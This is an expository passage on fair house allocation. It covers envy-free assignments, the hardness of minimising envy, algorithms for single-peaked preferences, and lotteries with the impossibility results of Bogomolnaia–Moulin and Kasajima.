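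## Envy and lotteries in house allocation

Suppose a council has more empty houses than applicants and must give each applicant one house. The crawler protects owners from losses, but nobody owns a house yet, so the council doesn't need that protection. It may still want to avoid envy. An assignment is envy-free if no applicant prefers another applicant's house to their own.

Empty houses cause no envy, so the number of envious agents can depend on which houses the council leaves empty. If rankings are strict, each agent has one favourite among the occupied houses and is free of envy only if they get it. So once the council has chosen which houses to fill, the largest number of agents it can free from envy is the number of those houses that are at least one agent's favourite.

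If there are as many houses as agents, the council has to fill every house, so an assignment can be envy-free only if all the agents have different first choices. If ten agents rank ten houses at random, the probability of this is about 1 in 2,756. Spare houses make an envy-free assignment much more likely to exist. *Envy-Freeness in House Allocation Problems* (Gan, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) proves that with random rankings and somewhat more than e × n ln n houses for n agents, one almost certainly exists when n is large.

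### Finding an envy-free assignment

Gan and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an envy-free assignment whenever one exists, for any rankings. It first checks whether every agent can get a different favourite house. If not, some group of agents has fewer favourites in total than members. The algorithm finds a minimal group of this kind, removes all the group's favourites, and repeats the check with the remaining houses. It reports failure if fewer houses than agents are left.

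Ruling out these houses is safe. Suppose an envy-free assignment used some of them. Every member of the group who likes one of the used houses best would have to get one. No smaller group has a shortage, so the members whose favourites are all unused can't outnumber the unused houses. But the whole group outnumbers these houses, so the other members must outnumber the used ones and can't all get one.

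The group must not contain a smaller group that also has fewer favourite houses than agents. Suppose there are four houses and three agents, two of whom like house 1 best while the third likes house 2 best. The three agents together have only two favourites, but ruling out both would leave two houses for three agents. The algorithm therefore uses the group of two and rules out only house 1, which leaves three houses and may be enough.

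### Why minimising envy is hard

When no envy-free assignment exists, the council may want as few envious agents as possible. Kamiyama, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation*, prove that finding such an assignment is NP-hard even if agents only approve or disapprove of each house. An algorithm can trivially make one agent envy-free, which is within a factor of n, the number of agents, of the maximum. But under a conjecture called the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1−γ) is NP-hard for every γ > 0, so no efficient algorithm can do much better.

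Kamiyama and colleagues' proofs use ties, but the problem is also hard with strict rankings. One can show this with Clique, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network of points and lines has k points that are all joined to one another. Madathil, Misra and Sethia (2024) also use Clique in *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation*.

The construction has a house for each point and each line, and two agents for each line. Both agents rank the houses of the line's two end points first, in opposite orders, and then the line's own house. Extra houses and agents ensure that exactly k houses stay empty, and they always add one envy-free agent.

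If all the points' houses are occupied, each is some agent's favourite. Emptying the houses of k points removes k favourites but adds one for every line that joins two of these points, because both of that line's agents now like the line's own house best. Four points that are all joined to each other have six lines between them, so emptying their houses removes four favourites and adds six. For k of at least 4, the number of envy-free agents reaches its highest possible value only if the network has k points that are all joined to each other.

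Single-peaked rankings rule out this construction because, by contiguity, the houses of any two joined points would have to be next to each other on the axis. A house has at most two neighbours, but in a group of four points all joined to one another, each house would need three.

### When agents share a favourite

Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025), in *Fair Societies*, study this problem for strict, complete rankings that are single-peaked on a known axis. Their method depends on what happens when several agents rank the same house first.

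If h is occupied, then of the agents who rank it first, only the one who gets it can be free of envy. If h is empty, at most two of them can be free of envy, one with a house to the left of h and one with a house to the right. If two had houses on the same side, both would prefer the house nearer to h, so the one with the farther house would be envious.

Leaving h empty therefore frees at most one more agent, and it may require leaving other houses empty too. Consider this example from Hosseini and colleagues, with four agents and seven houses numbered along the axis:

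| | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | h2, h1, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7 |
| Agent 2 | h4, h5, h6, h3, h2, h1, h7 |
| Agent 3 | h4, h5, h6, h3, h7, h2, h1 |
| Agent 4 | h4, h5, h6, h7, h3, h2, h1 |

Agents 2, 3 and 4 agree on their top three houses, h4, h5 and h6. If any of these is occupied, all three agents have the same favourite among the occupied houses. Only one of them can get it, so at least two will be envious unless the council leaves all three houses empty. Hosseini and colleagues call these houses the span of h4. The agents' rankings diverge beyond the span, where, by contiguity, each agent's next choice is the house just to its left or just to its right.

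The council has three spare houses, so it can leave every house in the span unassigned. Agent 1 then gets h2, agent 2 gets h3, agent 3 gets h1 and agent 4 gets h7, and only agent 3 is envious.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works as follows:

1. If only one agent ranks a house first, give it to that agent.
2. If the span of a shared favourite contains another shared favourite, give the house whose span it is to one of the agents who rank it first.
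3. Go through the other shared favourites from the smallest span to the largest. If enough houses would remain for everyone, leave the span empty and give the houses on either side of it to two agents who rank the shared favourite first. Otherwise, give the shared favourite to one of these agents.
4. Let the remaining agents choose in turn from the houses that don't have to stay empty.

Step 3 starts with the smallest spans because each emptied span is meant to free one extra agent, and smaller spans use up fewer spare houses. Hosseini and colleagues give a running time of O(K²) for K houses.

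However, step 3 can fail if a house next to the span is already taken. Suppose five agents have single-peaked rankings of seven houses that begin as follows:

| | Start of ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | h2, h1 |
| Agent 2 | h3, h2, h1 |
| Agent 3 | h3, h4 |
| Agent 4 | h6, h5, h4 |
| Agent 5 | h6, h5, h7 |

The algorithm gives h2 to agent 1 and then empties h3, whose span is just itself. But agent 2's next choice is h2, so emptying h3 frees no additional agent from envy. Only one spare house is left, which is too few to empty both h5 and h6, so at most three agents end up free of envy. Filling h3 and emptying h5 and h6 instead leaves four agents free of envy, because agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 can get h2, h3, h4 and h7.

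The problem still has a polynomial-time solution. An occupied house is somebody's favourite among the occupied houses exactly when some agent prefers it to the nearest occupied house on each side, because single-peaked preferences make that agent like the houses beyond those neighbours even less. A dynamic program can therefore choose the occupied houses from left to right, storing the maximum number of favourites so far for each combination of the last two occupied houses and the number filled. It runs in O(nK³) time, so it is slower than the greedy method, but it always gives the right answer.

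If preferences are single-dipped instead, each agent's favourite among the occupied houses is either the leftmost or the rightmost, so at most two agents can be free of envy. Hosseini and colleagues find the best assignment in O(K) time.

### Ties and other measures of envy

An assignment with the fewest envious agents can still have more envy overall than another assignment. In the example with four agents, agent 3 is the only envious one but envies all three others. If agent 3 gets h4 instead of h1, agents 2 and 4 each envy agent 3, and nobody else is envious. The number of envious agents rises from one to two, but the number of cases in which one agent envies another falls from three to two.

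Hosseini and colleagues leave open how to minimise other measures of envy for single-peaked rankings, and how to handle ties. Madathil and colleagues solve a special case with ties, in which each agent approves of an unbroken stretch of houses that starts at one end of the axis. For example, some families might accept any house close enough to a school at one end of a road, and others any house close enough to a hospital at the other end. In this case, polynomial-time algorithms can minimise the number of envious agents, the largest number of agents that any one agent envies, or the total number of cases of envy.

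When each agent approves of a stretch of houses starting at the left end, some assignment with the fewest envious agents fills an unbroken stretch of houses. Suppose an empty house has occupied houses on both sides. Moving the occupant on its right into it doesn't hurt that agent, since anyone who approves of the old house also approves of the new one. Nobody else becomes envious, because anyone who approves of the newly filled house also approves of the occupied house on its left. The algorithm can therefore try each stretch of n houses and match as many agents as possible with houses they approve of. When there are stretches from both ends, it divides the problem into two of this kind.

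### Houses that nobody gets

Avoiding envy can require leaving the best houses empty. Suppose two agents rank three houses on the axis h1, h2, h3. Agent 1 ranks them h2, h1, h3, and agent 2 ranks them h2, h3, h1. If either agent gets h2, the other is envious. Leaving h2 empty and giving h1 to agent 1 and h3 to agent 2 removes all envy, but this assignment isn't Pareto-optimal, because either agent could move into h2 without making the other worse off.

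In a Pareto-optimal assignment, every house that somebody ranks first must be occupied, because otherwise an agent who ranks it first could move in. An agent who doesn't get their first choice therefore envies whoever did get that house, so the number of envy-free agents is at most the number of different first choices. The council can always reach this number by giving each first-choice house to someone who ranks it first and letting everyone else choose in turn.

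An assignment can therefore be Pareto-optimal and also have as few envious agents as possible exactly when the largest possible number of envy-free agents equals the number of different first choices. In the example with two agents, these numbers are 2 and 1, so the council has to choose between the two aims. This test is valid for any strict rankings, and single-peakedness matters only because it makes the largest number of envy-free agents easy to compute.

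The loss of welfare from avoiding envy can be extreme. In an example from Madathil and colleagues, n agents all approve of the same n − 1 houses and of none of the other n. With ten agents and 19 houses, nine agents can get a house they approve of, but the tenth will envy them. To avoid envy, all ten must get houses they don't approve of.

### Simulations

Hosseini and colleagues tested how much welfare their algorithm loses on randomly generated single-peaked scores. They compared each assignment's welfare with the highest possible, which is easy to compute when each agent gets one house, and averaged the results over 1,000 problems with ten agents and between 10 and 25 houses. The average loss was small and fell to zero as the number of houses grew. This is plausible because agents are less likely to want the same house when there are more to choose from. Real tenants may agree much more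 than the simulated agents about which houses are best.

Another set of simulations used preferences with no single-peaked structure. There were six agents and between six and 11 houses, and each agent gave every house a random whole-number score from 0 to 10. The organiser started from an assignment with high welfare and could move only a limited number of agents. Most of the reduction in envy came from the first three or so moves, and further moves changed envy and welfare little.

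Some rearrangements reduce envy only when they are made together. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' examples, with five agents and eight houses, every agent is envious at first. Each of three rearrangements, made alone, leaves all five envious, but making all three removes all envy.

### Using lotteries

If two agents rank two houses the same way, any assignment favours one of them, but a lottery can give them equal chances. In a random assignment of n houses to n agents, each agent has a probability of getting each house. These probabilities add up to 1 for every agent and every house, and any table of probabilities with this property can be turned into a lottery over ordinary assignments.

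Stochastic dominance compares two lotteries using only an agent's ranking of the houses. One lottery is at least as good as another if, for every k, it gives the agent at least as high a chance of getting one of their top k houses. Some pairs of lotteries can't be compared this way, since one may offer a better chance of the first choice and the other a better chance of avoiding the last.

An organiser might want three properties:

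- Equal treatment: agents with the same ranking have the same chances.
- Efficiency: no other random assignment is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- Strategy-proofness: honesty always gives an agent a lottery at least as good as any they could get by lying.

Random priority, in which agents choose in a random order, is strategy-proof and treats equals equally, but it isn't efficient. Suppose two agents rank four houses x, y, z, w and two others rank them y, x, z, w. If both agents who prefer x choose first, the second of them takes y. So each of these two agents gets y with probability 1/12, and each of the others gets x with the same probability. All four would gain by exchanging these chances. The crawler with random starting houses gives the same chances, so it isn't efficient in this sense either.

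In house allocation, a lottery can be inefficient even if every assignment it might produce is Pareto-optimal, as can happen under random priority. By contrast, *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) shows that when a group with single-peaked preferences chooses one outcome for everybody, every lottery over Pareto-optimal outcomes is efficient.

The serial rule treats each house as a cake. Everyone eats their favourite remaining house at the same speed, moving on when it runs out, and the share of each house an agent has eaten is their probability of getting it. This rule is efficient and treats equals equally, but it isn't strategy-proof. Suppose two agents rank three houses x, y, z and a third ranks them y, z, x. If all three are honest, each of the first two gets x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If one of those two falsely claims to like y best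 and x second, that agent's probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid z.

### The impossibility

Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved in 2001 that no rule has all three properties when there are four or more agents and strict rankings are unrestricted. With three agents, random priority has all three. Kasajima proved in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible goods with single-peaked preferences* (2013) that the impossibility for four or more agents remains when preferences are single-peaked.

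The proof for four agents uses three rankings, xyzw, yxzw and yzxw, which are all single-peaked on the axis x, y, z, w. Suppose a rule has all three properties. If an agent swaps two neighbouring houses in their reported ranking, strategy-proofness means that their chances of the other two houses can't change. Otherwise, they would gain by lying when one of the two rankings was their true one. Efficiency also rules out any chances that two agents would both like to exchange. Together with equal treatment, these facts determine each agent's chance of getting z:

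| Agents' rankings | Each xyzw agent | Each yxzw agent | The yzxw agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two xyzw, two yxzw | 1/4 | 1/4 | – |
| Three xyzw, one yzxw | 1/4 | – | 1/4 |
| Three yxzw, one yzxw | – | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| One xyzw, two yxzw, one yzxw | 1/6 | 5/24 | 5/12 |
| Two xyzw, one yxzw, one yzxw | 5/24 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For example, if every agent reports yxzw, each has a 1/4 chance of each house. If one agent switches to yzxw, that agent's chances of y and w stay at 1/4. Under an efficient rule, the agent has no chance of x, because they could trade it for another agent's chance of z and both would gain. The agent therefore gets z with probability 1/2, and the others share the remaining 1/2 equally, at 1/6 each.

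The contradiction comes in the last row:

- By reporting yxzw, the yzxw agent would produce the first row, where their chances of y and w are 1/2 and 1/4. These chances can't change, and efficiency again rules out x, so their chance of z is 1/4.
- If the agent who ranks y first and x second reported xyzw instead, there would be three xyzw agents and one yzxw agent, as in the second row. This swaps only x and y, so that agent's chance of z is also 1/4.
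- By reporting yxzw, either xyzw agent would produce the fourth row, so their chance of z is 5/24.

These chances add up to 11/12. Somebody must get z, so they should add up to 1, and no such rule exists.

Kasajima extends the proof to more than four agents by adding agents who each like a different new house best. Efficiency requires that they get these houses, which leaves the original four with the same problem. The impossibility also holds when there are more houses than agents.

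### When everyone shares a peak

*Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences* (Chang and Chun, 2016) shows that, with at least four agents, the impossibility remains even if all agents have the same peak, unless that peak is at one end of the axis. In that case everyone has the same ranking, and giving each agent an equal chance of every house satisfies all three properties.

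For four agents, the same table proves this if everyone ranks w first instead of last. The rankings become wxyz, wyxz and wyzx, all single-peaked on the axis x, w, y, z. Everyone then has a 1/4 chance of w, and the chances of z still add up to 11/12 in the last case. With more agents, Chang and Chun need agents to disagree only about the order of the three least popular houses.

An organiser who accepts a weaker form of strategy-proofness can keep the other two properties. Under the serial rule with strict rankings, an agent who lies may get a lottery that can't be compared with the honest one, but never one that stochastically dominates it. The rule also ensures that each agent finds their own lottery at least as good as anyone else's. Kasajima shows that no rule can combine these properties when there are four or more agents who may be indifferent between houses on opposite sides of their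 peak, and Chang and Chun extend this result to agents who all have the same peak.
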